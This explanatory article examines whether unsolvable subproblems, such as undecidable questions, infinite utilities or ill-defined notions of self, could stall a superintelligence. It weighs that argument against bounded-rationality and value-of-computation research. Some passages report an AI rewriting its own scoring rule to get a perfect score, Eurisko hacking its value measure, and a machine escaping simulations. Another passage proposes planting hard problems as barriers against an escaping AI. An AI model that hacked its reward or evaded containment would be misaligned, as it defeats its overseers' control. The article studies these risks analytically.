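# Intelligence traps: could unsolvable subproblems stall a superintelligence?

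## What the argument claims and the concepts it uses

An intelligence trap is a subproblem that an agent treats as necessary, cannot complete, and does not abandon. An agent is any system that picks actions to reach a goal. The argument concerns superintelligences, hypothetical AI systems that far outperform the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. It holds that a superintelligence might work forever on a question that it thinks it must settle to reach its goal but cannot, such as whether its own reasoning is sound or what counts as itself. A common view is instead that such a system would keep getting better at reaching its goals until physics or a rival stopped it.

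The argument has no standard text and goes by several names. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* uses the terms "AI halting" and "philosophical landmines" (ideas that could make an AI system halt, loop or turn dangerous). Other writers prefer "philosophical stoppers". The phrase "intelligence trap" more often refers to clever people arguing themselves into a position and staying there, as in School of Thinking's *The Intelligence Trap*. In the theory of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), a "trap" is a bad state that the agent can never leave.

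### The four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The agent's goal depends on some subproblem.
2. The agent cannot complete that subproblem with certainty.
3. The agent will not act until it has completed the subproblem.
4. The agent will not drop the subproblem or put an easier one in its place.

Therefore the agent stalls: it keeps running but makes no further progress on its main goal.

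Suppose a machine's goal is to wipe out malaria. It works out that a successor, a smarter version of itself, would do the job faster. It writes the code but refuses to switch the successor on until it has proved that the successor will never make a serious mistake. If no such proof exists, the machine is stuck. Premise 3 rules out testing the successor thoroughly and accepting the remaining risk. Premise 4 rules out going back to fighting malaria with the abilities it already has, or settling for a proof of something weaker. So the machine keeps looking for the proof instead of fighting malaria.

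The conclusion follows from the premises, so the remaining question is whether any real agent would satisfy all four. Part of premise 1 needs little argument. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, says "There is no atomic act of 'thinking'", meaning that an agent has to break the task of figuring something out into smaller computations. This shows that an agent will have subproblems, but not that its goal depends on any particular one of them, since a task can often be split in more than one way.

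Premise 2 is often true, and people on both sides mostly grant it. They disagree about premises 3 and 4, which describe how the agent behaves when it meets something it cannot finish. On the forum LessWrong, Nathan1123 (2025) asked in *Implication of Uncomputable Problems* whether problems that no computer can solve might limit even a very powerful AI system, and whether people could use such a problem to contain it or shut it down. A commenter, Viliam, replied that the same problems limit humans too, and that the result would probably depend on the system's architecture, but that the system "probably just won't care". That is a guess, but it addresses the agent's behavior, which matters because an impossible problem stops only an agent that insists on solving it.

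Stalling also differs from some outcomes that look like it. Turchin and Denkenberger note that an AI system in an infinite loop would look to outsiders as if it had halted. They use "AI halting" for both cases, and also for software bugs and for a system that has finished its job. They consider halting at a late stage of AI development a low-probability event. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) makes a related argument about a system that discovers how to rewrite its own utility function, the measure of how well it is doing. Such a system ends up idle because it has found an easy way to get a perfect score, whereas a stalled agent is still trying and has found no way to score at all.

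### Four kinds of unsolvable problem

People call a problem unsolvable for at least four reasons, and an agent's chances of getting past it depend on which one applies.

**Undecidable problems.** A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish on a given input or run for ever. The proof that no algorithm can do this for every program goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Then someone could write a program G that feeds its own code to H and does the opposite of whatever H outputs. If H outputs "finishes", G loops for ever, and if H outputs "runs for ever", G stops. H is wrong about G in both cases, so H cannot exist.

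Turing's proof shows that no single method can determine for every program whether it will halt, but it doesn't identify a particular program for which nobody can ever find out. Turchin and Denkenberger miss this when they write that, since an AI system is a computer program, nobody can predict whether or when it will halt. Engineers have tools that automatically prove that particular programs finish, including some Windows device drivers. These tools are consistent with Turing's result because they can also output "unknown", though it takes skill to make that output rare.

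The Busy Beaver puzzle illustrates how far one can get with single cases. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a short table of rules (its "states") for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any machine with *n* states and two symbols takes when started on a blank tape, not counting machines that never stop. No algorithm computes S(*n*) for every *n*. If one did, it would solve the halting problem for these machines, because a machine still running after S(*n*) steps will never stop. In 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5).

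Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that the value is 47,176,870. They reduced nearly 17 trillion five-state machines to 181,385,789 that they had to examine, then determined whether each one halts. Since no universal method can exist, they applied a series of partial methods, each of which handles a large family of machines. None of these methods worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed their own proofs. One of them runs for more than 5 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it enters a repeating loop.

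Undecidability alone does not trap an agent, because the agent needs an answer to its own question, not to every question of the same type. But some single questions are very hard. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, open since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Another machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in ZF, a set of axioms that can serve as a foundation for most of mathematics, and halts if it finds one.

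Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to the second machine. A formal system is a fixed list of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if those rules cannot produce a contradiction. The theorem, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, is that a consistent system able to do a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If ZF is consistent, the 748-state machine runs for ever and ZF cannot prove that it does. A stronger system can prove it, but the stronger system's own consistency is then an open question. An agent that reasons entirely inside one such system and demands a proof of that system's consistency has set itself an impossible task, though the theorem does not require an agent to demand that proof. Löb's theorem, which is closely related, creates a similar problem for proofs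 about an agent's successors.

**Some problems have a known method of solution that would take too much computation to run.** Every physical computer has a finite memory, so it has finitely many configurations, and without outside input it must eventually either stop or repeat one. Checking for a repeat therefore solves the halting problem for real computers. But a computer with a million two-state parts has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> configurations, a number about 300,000 digits long. A device that had checked a billion billion configurations every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10<sup>36</sup> of them. More hardware helps with this kind of problem, which is not true of every kind of unsolvable problem, but in this example no amount of hardware that fits in the visible universe would be enough.

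**Ill-defined problems.** Suppose an AI system has the goal of keeping itself running, and its engineers copy it onto a second machine and delete the original. Did the system keep itself running? "Itself" might mean the program, that particular run of it, or the whole series of versions the company has released. If neither the goal nor anything else settles which is meant, the question has no correct answer, and more computation won't find one. Someone, perhaps the system, has to decide what the word means. Philosophers dispute whether personal identity is like this. An agent that believed there was a hidden fact about it might keep searching for that fact, where another agent would pick a definition.

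**Empirical problems.** No amount of evidence makes a claim about the future certain. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) divides the question of whether an agent's actions will turn out well into two parts. Verification means checking whether the software meets its specification. A proof might settle this, but engineers would need a new proof for every revision. Validation means checking whether the specification was the right one for the world in which the agent operates. The paper concludes that even a hard-won success in verification gives only "limited comfort, much less certainty" that the results will be desirable.

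This kind of empirical doubt also applies to mathematics. According to *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), more computing can raise the probability that a proof or program is free of errors, but can never verify it completely. The proof of S(5) is a fair test of that claim because it has been checked about as carefully as a proof can be. The proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every logical step, accepted the whole proof. Blanchard and colleagues still note that anyone who accepts such a result has to trust that the proof assistant works properly.

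If "certainty" means the absence of any possible doubt, premise 2 is true of nearly everything, including whether the agent's clock is right. This makes the premise easy to defend but causes a problem later in the argument. An agent that demanded such certainty before every step would never have taken the first one, so it would hardly have become superintelligent. The argument therefore requires an unusual agent that accepts doubt about almost everything but demands certainty on one particular point.

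### Acting without certainty

The usual theory of rational choice has no certainty requirement in it, that is, no rule that forbids acting until a subproblem is settled beyond any doubt. On this theory an agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how good the outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that action:

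$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

Here *a* is the action, *s* runs over the possible outcomes, *P* is probability and *U* is utility. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

Some invented figures illustrate the malaria machine's choice. A sound successor is worth 100, an unsound one is worth −1,000, and carrying on without a successor is worth 20. If the machine assigns a 99% probability to the successor being sound, switching it on has an expected utility of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89. This is more than 20, so the machine switches it on. At 90% the expected utility is −10, so the machine carries on without it. The threshold is about 93%. The machine doesn't stall at any probability, because carrying on is one of the options it compares. Premise 3 therefore also needs either a rule outside the calculation that overrides it, or an unsound successor that is infinitely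 bad, so that any chance of one outweighs everything else.

The calculation itself takes work, however. Doyle (1998), in *Bounded Rationality*, describes an ideal agent with a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes and a complete and consistent set of probabilities, and nobody has either. Bounded rationality is the study of rational choice by agents whose time, information and computing power are limited. The economist Herbert Simon set out its programme in 1955, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. He proposed replacing the all-knowing "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms really have. A superintelligence would have far wider limits than the organisms Simon had in mind, but it would still have limits, as the computer with a million parts shows.

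Simon's best-known proposal for such agents is satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then stopping. In one common version, if nothing has met the standard after a certain time, the agent lowers it and continues searching. Used-car dealers do this when they cut the price of a car by a few per cent each time it has stood unsold for some weeks. An agent that treated proof in the same way would look for a full proof for a while, then for a proof of something weaker, then for a good record in tests. Premise 4 denies that the agent ever lowers the standard.

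Whether it ought to is a philosophical question that also arises for people. Nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency, because the number of combinations to compare grows far too fast. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some epistemologists infer that full consistency is the wrong standard for people, since nobody can meet it. Another response is to keep the standard as an ideal and accept that everyone falls short of it. People who take this view still act on beliefs they have never checked, while the agent in the argument shares their ideal but will not act until it has met it.

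## The case that unsolvable subproblems could stall a superintelligence

If the malaria machine compares expected utilities, it can escape the trap by weighing the search for a proof against other uses of its time. But weighing options won't help a machine that can no longer tell whether its goal is worth pursuing, or that works out that every action has the same score, because its method of choosing has failed. The best case for stalling rests on questions like these, which could stall even a machine that doesn't demand certainty about everything.

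### The list of landmines

Turchin and Denkenberger list six such questions under the name "philosophical landmines", and warn that there may be others too complex for people to imagine.

Turchin and Denkenberger begin with the problem of justifying a goal. David Hume argued in 1739 that facts about what is do not establish what ought to be. An AI system might apply this to itself, conclude that its goals are arbitrary, and halt. They think this is especially likely in a system that can modify its goals. Their example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in which an AI system would work out what people would want if they had more time and intelligence, and then act on that. Such a system is designed to look for the right goals, so its main goal depends on the question of how goals can be justified.

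The argument is weaker for a system with a fixed goal. The malaria machine could accept that no fact about the universe obliges anyone to wipe out malaria, and keep working. A rule against acting on unproven goals would itself be an "ought" that nobody can prove. A machine that did halt for this reason would have quit rather than stalled, because it would have answered its question before stopping.

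Turchin and Denkenberger think contradictory goals could also make a system halt, though they give the idea only a sentence. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a machine that acts only after proving an action is best might halt because it could prove this of every action, and prove the opposite as well. But a machine that gave its goals numerical weights would trade them off, as people do when they want both to save money and to travel. The list also includes the limits that Löb's theorem places on what an AI system can prove about its future versions.

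Infinite quantities cause more trouble. Suppose the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many happy people. Wiping out malaria on Earth adds a finite amount of good, say a billion units, to a total that is already infinite:

$$\infty + 10^9 = \infty$$

Doing nothing also gives a total of ∞, as does everything else the machine could do, so all its options tie. If the universe also contains infinitely many unhappy people, the total is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Turchin and Denkenberger, who cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom for this problem, add the case of a machine whose goal is to make humans immortal. If the universe will end, every plan fails and scores zero.

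A machine can still act when its options tie. It could choose at random, though it would then no longer be pursuing its goal in any useful sense. It could score only the difference its action makes, which is a billion units for wiping out malaria and zero for doing nothing. In the immortality case, it could count years of life instead. These repairs are sensible, but each replaces the original question with an easier one, which premise 4 rules out. Infinite utility is the most convincing item on the list because a machine that could not change how it scores outcomes would have a serious problem here.

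The two remaining items are less convincing. A machine might conclude that it probably lives in a simulation nested inside other simulations. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that it would then try to escape or to please the owners of as many levels as possible. Either response could be dangerous, but a machine trying to escape has not halted. The machine might also come to doubt that it exists. Descartes took his own thinking as proof of his existence, but Turchin and Denkenberger imagine that a system without inner experience could not do the same. They call this a "Cartesian crisis". Such doubt seems unlikely to stop a machine from, say, ordering mosquito nets, unless its goal mentions its own survival or experiences.

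### What would fail with the machine

Turchin and Denkenberger count halting as a danger because people might by then have handed control to a "singleton", a single AI system that governs the world. If it halted, the systems it controlled would stop working, possibly including critical infrastructure, brain implants and defences against other AI systems. Some, such as military drones, might instead carry on without supervision and could start wars. A halt would be more dangerous if the singleton were more advanced.

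Besides philosophical problems, Turchin and Denkenberger describe technical failures that could halt an AI, such as a flipped bit in the memory that holds its goal or a bug left by an early programmer. Self-improvement is another risk, because a system that rewrites its code may have to shut down the running version and start the new one, and the changeover may fail. They hope that a superhuman system would design something like a "safe mode" to recover from most bugs. They expect the risk of AI failures to peak between the first self-improving system and the point when one or more systems gain global power, then fall, because they consider late-stage halting unlikely. They don't give a figure for how unlikely it is, and they leave estimates of the relative probability of each risk to future work.

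### Where the landmines came from

Turchin and Denkenberger use the term "philosophical landmines" for ideas that stop a machine, and they cite the computer engineer Wei Dai (2013), in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, for the idea. An anonymous LessWrong user coined the phrase in another 2013 post, with a very different meaning. That post, which *LW4EA Philosophical Landmines* reprints in part, is about words that set off ready-made answers in conversations between people. When the user mentioned "truth" to a sister, she answered with a stock line about how nobody can really say what's true. The user answered with stock lines learned on LessWrong, and later realised that both of them had stopped thinking. The word "consequentialism" had a similar effect when advice to think about the results of one's actions turned into an argument about the moral theory of that name.

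Dai's argument is closer to the intelligence trap, though he does not use the word "landmine". He was discussing a plan for a small team to build "friendly AI", meaning a superintelligence that is safe by design. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, had written that such a team should adopt very high standards of proof and abandon any design that it could not show to be safe. Dai objected that any design involves many philosophical assumptions, and that philosophers have fully solved "virtually no significant problems". In support, a commenter cited the philosopher David Chalmers's account of a 2009 survey in which about 1,000 professional philosophers answered thirty important questions in their field. On the major questions, they typically split between 50–50 and 70–30. Dai asked how a team could ever reach a high standard of proof on such questions.

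This is nearly the four-premise argument, with human designers in place of the machine. Shulman's rule serves as premise 3, and he recommends it as a safety measure.

Paul Christiano, then affiliated with MIRI, and Yudkowsky disputed other premises. Christiano argued that people can usually reach a goal in many ways, which are unlikely to all require the same impossible step. Dai answered that each design would bring its own hard philosophical problems. Christiano had suggested building machines that leave their human owners in control, and Dai gave the example of defining "remain in control". This is the best defence of premise 1 in the exchange, though Christiano replied that one can achieve a thing without being able to define it formally. Yudkowsky expected the answers to fit on a page once people had cleared up the confusion. Dai pointed out that the answer to "P = NP?", a famous open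 question about which problems computers can solve quickly, fits in a single bit and is still hard to find.

Dai did not expect the team to stall, however. He feared that Yudkowsky would solve the problems incorrectly while thinking he was right. A superintelligence could make the same mistake, and it would then keep acting confidently on a wrong answer.

### Stoppers as a barrier

Writers who discuss "philosophical stoppers" also describe breakers and distorters. A breaker is an idea that makes an agent break down, a stopper makes it get stuck, and a distorter makes it act at random. For AI systems, they give a logical contradiction in a program that reasons with symbols as an example of a breaker, an inability to generalise from examples as a stopper, and a learned component that pursues a goal of its own as a distorter.

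These writers see a possible benefit where Turchin and Denkenberger see a danger. If an unsafe AI system would meet a stopper on its way to superintelligence, and the same problem does not trouble people, engineers could keep that barrier in place by leaving the problem unsolved. A more active version is to place hard philosophical problems where an escaping system would come across them. The two views are compatible, since a halt does serious harm only once people rely on the system. But the barrier may fail, because a system stuck on one way of improving might switch to another, such as evolutionary search, and become less predictable.

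One reply to these writers is that engineers tend to solve such problems piece by piece, without meaning to do philosophy. People have long asked how a symbol such as "dog" comes to refer to actual dogs. Better neural networks, faster hardware and more data now let image classifiers label photographs of dogs quite reliably, without anyone having to settle the general question first. A self-driving car likewise reaches its destination without a complete theory of how its goals relate to the world.

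This reply counts mainly against premise 4, since the engineers replaced a hard question with an easier one and continued their work. It is weaker where practice gives no feedback. Engineers notice when a classifier labels a cat as a dog, but they would have no comparable way to find out that a machine was using the wrong method to add up infinite quantities.

Fiction has depicted both machines that get stuck and impossible tasks used as weapons. In Isaac Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), a robot circles a pool of selenium because its order to go there and its rule to protect itself balance each other. In the *Star Trek* episode "Wolf in the Fold" (1967), Spock drives a hostile being out of the ship's computer by ordering the computer to compute pi to the last digit.

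### Obstacles to self-improvement

Other authors focus on the task of making oneself more intelligent. In recursive self-improvement, a system keeps improving itself and also gets better at doing so. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reviews the arguments that this may be impossible.

One of them is the "Munchausen obstacle", named after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A system complex enough to improve itself may be too complex for it to understand. Yampolskiy compares such a system to a squirrel, which cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. Getting smarter might not help, because a smarter system may also be more complex. If the intelligence a system needs to understand itself grows faster than the intelligence it has, a system that once understood itself completely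 could lose that ability as it improved.

Yampolskiy also describes an infinite regress of self-models. Suppose a program with 1,000 gigabytes of memory tries to predict its own behaviour by simulating itself completely. The simulation needs all 1,000 gigabytes, which leaves nowhere to store the result. If the program adds a disk for it, the disk becomes part of the system, so a complete simulation has to include the disk too, and the same problem recurs with each further addition.

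The regress rules out only complete self-simulation. A program can still read its own source code, which may take up a small part of its memory, or run a modified copy on a separate machine and test it. The Munchausen obstacle is harder to assess because nobody knows how fast the difficulty of self-understanding grows. But a system may not need to understand all of itself at once. It could improve and test one component at a time, much as a company can improve an aircraft that no single engineer fully understands.

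Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible, meaning that no program can rewrite itself to solve a problem it could not solve before. If a program that cannot solve some problem X rewrites itself and then solves X, the rewriting was part of how it solved X. The program could therefore solve X all along, which contradicts the starting assumption. This proof works only if "cannot" means "could never solve, by any route, however long", and then it shows only that the final ability was present in some roundabout form from the start. If "cannot" means "cannot solve with its present methods in the time available", there is no contradiction. For example, a person who cannot multiply two 50-digit numbers in a second can build a calculator that does.

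The obstacle in Yampolskiy's review that most resembles a stall is the "procrastination paradox". A system finds an improvement that it could make tomorrow just as well as today. The same will be true tomorrow, so the system may put off the change for ever, even though it can prove that the change is desirable. The problem goes away if waiting is any worse than acting now, as it is for a machine that fights malaria, since people die while it waits.

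Yampolskiy himself easily gets past one philosophical problem. A system that keeps rewriting itself may replace most of its code, which makes it unclear what "self" refers to. He suggests calling the process "recursive source-code improvement" instead, and treating each version as a different system that serves the same goals better. A machine could get past the problem in the same way.

Even if some of these obstacles are real, they lead to a plateau, where the machine stops getting smarter but keeps its existing abilities. The machine stalls only if its goal depends on further improvement and it won't continue without that improvement.

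*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examines an older claim about such plateaus. Researchers had tried for decades to build programs that learn and improve without limit, but the programs kept stalling at a low level. Some concluded that the whole idea was a mistake and called it the "bootstrap fallacy". Their evidence, as Hall presents it, was that programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, while more general programs "learned" only when someone programmed them. The best-known cases are the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which at first seemed to work well. Animals also have a ceiling, and chimpanzees will never build an AI system as clever as a chimpanzee. Such ceilings can also be expected on theoretical grounds, because every learner needs built-in assumptions, and stronger assumptions make it learn faster but over a narrower range.

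Hall ultimately rejects this as a general claim. He argues that if search always stalled, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. The argument he finds most compelling is that the scientific community has no apparent upper limit on what it can learn, even though each scientist has one, and that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that imitates the whole community. The community is also a useful comparison for the intelligence trap, because mathematicians cannot prove within ZF that ZF is consistent, yet they go on proving other theorems.

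More recent doubts about self-improvement concern growth rates. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the prediction of a rapid rise far beyond human intelligence rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss frictions that could slow or halt progress beyond human-level AI, but leave open how large the effect would be. They note that growth in finite natural systems typically levels off, and that nobody knows where this will happen for AI research done by AI systems, which has "only just begun". A machine's progress could level off in this way without the machine getting stuck on any one question.

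### When success is too easy

*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* also ends with an idle machine, but for a different reason. Its example is a sliding-block puzzle, a 3 × 3 grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. After *n* moves, the program scores 100 − *n* if the tiles are in order and −*n* if they are not. The shortest solution in this example takes two moves, so the best possible score is 98. If the program can also rewrite its scoring rule so that every position scores infinity, it gets a better score without solving the puzzle and has no reason to move the tiles again. The paper argues that designers cannot prevent this, because a superintelligence could by definition defeat any protection they came up with.

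The example uses the new scoring rule to rate the rewrite, but the program has to decide whether to make the rewrite while it still has the old rule. By the old rule, a changed rule and a jumbled grid score less than zero. The argument works better for a machine whose goal is a high number from its scoring system, however that number is produced. Turchin and Denkenberger report something similar in Eurisko, where one rule hacked the program's internal measure of value. A machine that hacked its score this way would have no unsolved problem left, so none of the four premises would apply to it.

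### Which premises have support

The numbers in the table stand for the four premises: (1) the goal depends on the subproblem, (2) the system cannot be certain of the answer, (3) it does not act without certainty, and (4) it does not drop or replace the subproblem.

| Source | Gives reasons for | Assumes or rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Turchin and Denkenberger | 2, and 1 for systems that can modify their goals | Assume 3 and 4 |
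| Dai | 1 and 2, for human designers | Takes 3 from Shulman; rejects 4, since he wants people to try other strategies |
| Writers on "stoppers" | None in general | Assume all four |
| Yampolskiy | 2, for complete self-understanding | Would need 1, 3 and 4 to get from a plateau to a stall |
| Hall | None | Rejects a general ceiling on self-improvement |
| *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* | None | Needs none of them |

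Premises 3 and 4 have the least support, but Shulman's advice suggests how a machine might come to satisfy them. Designers who hold themselves to a standard of proof might build the same requirement into the machine and protect it from change. Yampolskiy asks whether some parts of a self-improving system, such as its goals and the module that checks new versions, must stay fixed. If that module accepted only complete proofs and the machine could not alter it, the machine might see that the requirement was unreasonable and still be unable to drop it. The malaria machine could keep fighting malaria with its existing abilities if the requirement applied only to its successors, but it would stop altogether if the requirement applied to every action.

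## The case that a capable agent stops when further thought costs more than it is worth

Research on bounded rationality gives reason to expect that a capable machine would drop a subproblem it cannot finish. Thinking takes time and computing power that the machine could use to pursue its goal in other ways, so a machine that is good at reaching its goal will work on a question only while the answer is likely to be worth the effort. Working forever on an impossible proof would then be a mistake, and a superintelligence should make such mistakes less often than people do.

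### Standards that fall after failure

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) saw no evidence that people can, or do, rank outcomes and assign probabilities in any complex situation as completely as the usual theory of choice demands. He estimated that the next eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game can unfold in about 10<sup>24</sup> legal ways. In each of two test positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines because he looked only for ones that led to a clearly won position.

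Satisficing depends on the standard the agent sets, which psychologists call an aspiration level. Simon's example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. If nobody offered that much and the seller never lowered the price, the house would never sell, and the seller would be stuck much like the malaria machine waiting for its proof. In Simon's account, the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a run of failures eventually brings it down to something the seller can get. In a 1956 sequel, Simon argued that living things generally satisfice rather than optimise.

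Simon showed that a seller who knows how likely each offer is can calculate how the minimum price should fall by working backwards from the last day. Each day's minimum equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and carrying on. Suppose the seller is sure of getting $14,000 on the last day. The day before, the seller should take any offer above $14,000 and refuse anything lower. Two days before the end, the minimum should be a little higher, because a good offer might still arrive the next day.

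Simon also described looking for new options as a response to failure. He thought that more persistent creatures would rely more on this and less on lowering their standards. A superintelligence might be extremely persistent, since it could think of far more options than a person. Its search would still end if its standard fell at all, but Simon offered the falling standard as a "vague principle" based on common experience of human behavior. The principle shows that stopping after failure is possible and normal for people, but a very different kind of agent might not do it.

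### Putting a price on thought

In a 1967 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. The usual theory assumes that people know everything that follows logically from what they know, so the person would have to compute the digit to comply with it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to a paradox, but could not prove it.

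The statistician I. J. Good called perfect rationality "type I" and defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian, 1995). A type II agent chooses the combination of thinking and acting that has the highest expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by thinking.

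The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a rule for single computations. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the cost of the time it takes. If the agent would do only one more computation, *c*, before acting, this is

$$VOC(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a EU(a \mid \text{result of } c)\right] - \max_a EU(a) - \text{cost}(c)$$

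The first term is what the agent can expect from its best action after seeing the result, and the second is what it can expect from its best action now. The full definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) also counts the benefits and costs of further computations the agent may perform after *c*. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops thinking and acts. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same rule to AI systems that generate text. To show why the right amount of thought varies, it gives the examples of a driver who has to avoid a sudden obstacle and someone choosing a retirement investment.

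The malaria machine can use this rule to work out how much a proof is worth. Suppose again that a sound successor is worth 100, an unsound one −1,000 and no successor 20, so that switching one on at a 99% probability of soundness has an expected utility of 89. If a perfect test could first show whether the successor was sound, the machine would switch it on if it passed and carry on alone if it failed. Its expected utility would then be 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 20 = 99.2, so the test is worth up to 10.2 units. If ordinary testing has already raised the probability of soundness to 99.99%, the same calculation puts the value of a perfect test at about 0.1. The machine should then forgo the remaining certainty if getting it would mean giving up more than 0.1 units of malaria control.

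Some questions are worth nothing under this rule because no answer would change what the agent does. If the malaria machine would order mosquito nets whether or not it lives in a simulation, it has no reason to spend an hour on that question. The rule therefore lets an agent skip several of the landmines in Turchin and Denkenberger's list. Infinite utility remains a problem, because a machine that scores every action as infinite or undefined cannot calculate how much a better decision would be worth.

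### How long the agent keeps trying

An example shows how the rule leads an agent to stop working on a problem that may have no solution. A solution is worth 100 units more than the agent's next-best plan, and each hour of work subtracts 2 units. The agent initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the problem is solvable. If it is, each hour of work has a 20% chance of solving it.

Each failure is evidence that the problem is unsolvable. The odds of solvability start at 0.3 to 0.7, and every failed hour multiplies them by 0.8, the chance that an hour fails when the problem is solvable. After *t* failures they are

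$$\frac{P(\text{solvable})}{P(\text{unsolvable})} = \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 0.8^t$$

The agent works another hour if the expected gain, P(solvable) × 0.2 × 100, is greater than the 2 it loses by spending the hour, so it continues while the problem has more than a 10% chance of being solvable.

| Failed hours so far | Probability that the problem is solvable | Expected gain from one more hour |
|---|---|---|
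| 0 | 30.0% | 6.00 |
| 1 | 25.5% | 5.11 |
| 3 | 18.0% | 3.60 |
| 5 | 12.3% | 2.46 |
| 6 | 10.1% | 2.02 |
| 7 | 8.2% | 1.65 |

The agent stops after seven failed hours. It has not shown that the problem is unsolvable, and still thinks there is about a one in twelve chance that it can be solved. The plan was still worth trying, because at the start it had a 24% chance of finding the solution and an expected profit of about 11.5 units, and would take about six hours on average.

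Higher stakes make the agent work longer, but its effort grows much more slowly than the stake. If the solution is worth 10,000 units, a hundredfold increase, the agent stops after 28 failures, which is four times the effort. Another hundredfold increase, to a million units, raises the limit to 48. Cutting the cost of an hour to a hundredth has the same effect as raising the stake a hundredfold, because the rule depends only on the ratio of stake to cost. This matters for a superintelligence, whose cost per hour of thinking could be very low.

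Any of four changes would keep the agent from stopping. If a solution had unlimited value, any chance of finding one would justify another hour of thought. If thinking used no time or resources, the agent would have no reason to give up. If the agent required certainty, it would never compare continuing with stopping. And if it began by assigning a probability of exactly 1 to the problem being solvable, no amount of failure would lower it.

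The fourfold result also depends on the agent knowing that an hour's work on a solvable problem has a 20% chance of success. If the agent instead considers every hourly chance from 0 to 100% equally likely, it stops after three failures when a solution is worth 100 and after 45, fifteen times as many, when a solution is worth 10,000. An agent unsure how hard a problem is can thus increase its effort much more when the stakes rise, though it still stops.

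### A limit on the average amount of thought

The rule in the example looks only one hour ahead. A one-step rule like this can make an agent stop too early, because several computations together may change a decision that no single one would change. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) shows that continuing is best whenever an agent following the one-step rule would continue, and that stopping is best if the agent would stop now and in every situation it could reach from here. The same reasoning covers the example, where each failure makes the next hour less promising and a success ends the work.

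Their most important result for the intelligence trap limits how long the best policy thinks on average. An agent chooses among several options of unknown value and can run simulations to learn more about them, each at the same cost *c*. If *N* is the number of computations it performs, then under the best policy

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{1}{c}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i U_i\right] - \max_i \mu_i\right)$$

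Here *U<sub>i</sub>* is the true utility of option *i* and *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's current estimate of it. The bracket is the value of perfect information, meaning how much better the agent could expect to do if it learned the true values without having to compute them. Computation cannot, on average, gain the agent more than this, so an agent that expects computing to use up more utility than that would do better to act at once. The best policy therefore stops with probability one.

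In the example, the same argument limits the agent's average thinking time to 15 hours. Being given the solution whenever one existed would add 0.3 × 100 = 30 units on average, and each hour of thought subtracts 2. The agent actually averages six hours. With a stake of 10,000 units, the limit is 1,500 hours and the actual average is about 21, so the limit can be very loose.

A limit on the average number of simulations also doesn't set a maximum for any single run. Hay and colleagues give a case where one option succeeds half the time and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent simulates the second option and counts its successes and failures. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the best policy is to continue until the two counts differ by two. Successes and failures can keep alternating, so no fixed number of simulations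 is always enough. This is why *Selecting Computations* says in its introduction that an optimal policy can "compute forever". But the probability of a long run falls quickly. Starting from a tie, the chance of another tie two simulations later is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 (the paper gives 1/3, apparently a slip), so the chance of still being undecided after twenty simulations is about 3 in 10,000.

They also prove a maximum for a choice between two options, one that succeeds at a known rate and one whose success rate the agent considers equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If success is worth 1 and each simulation costs *c*, the best policy runs at most 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, whatever the results. When *c* is 0.001, the maximum is 247.

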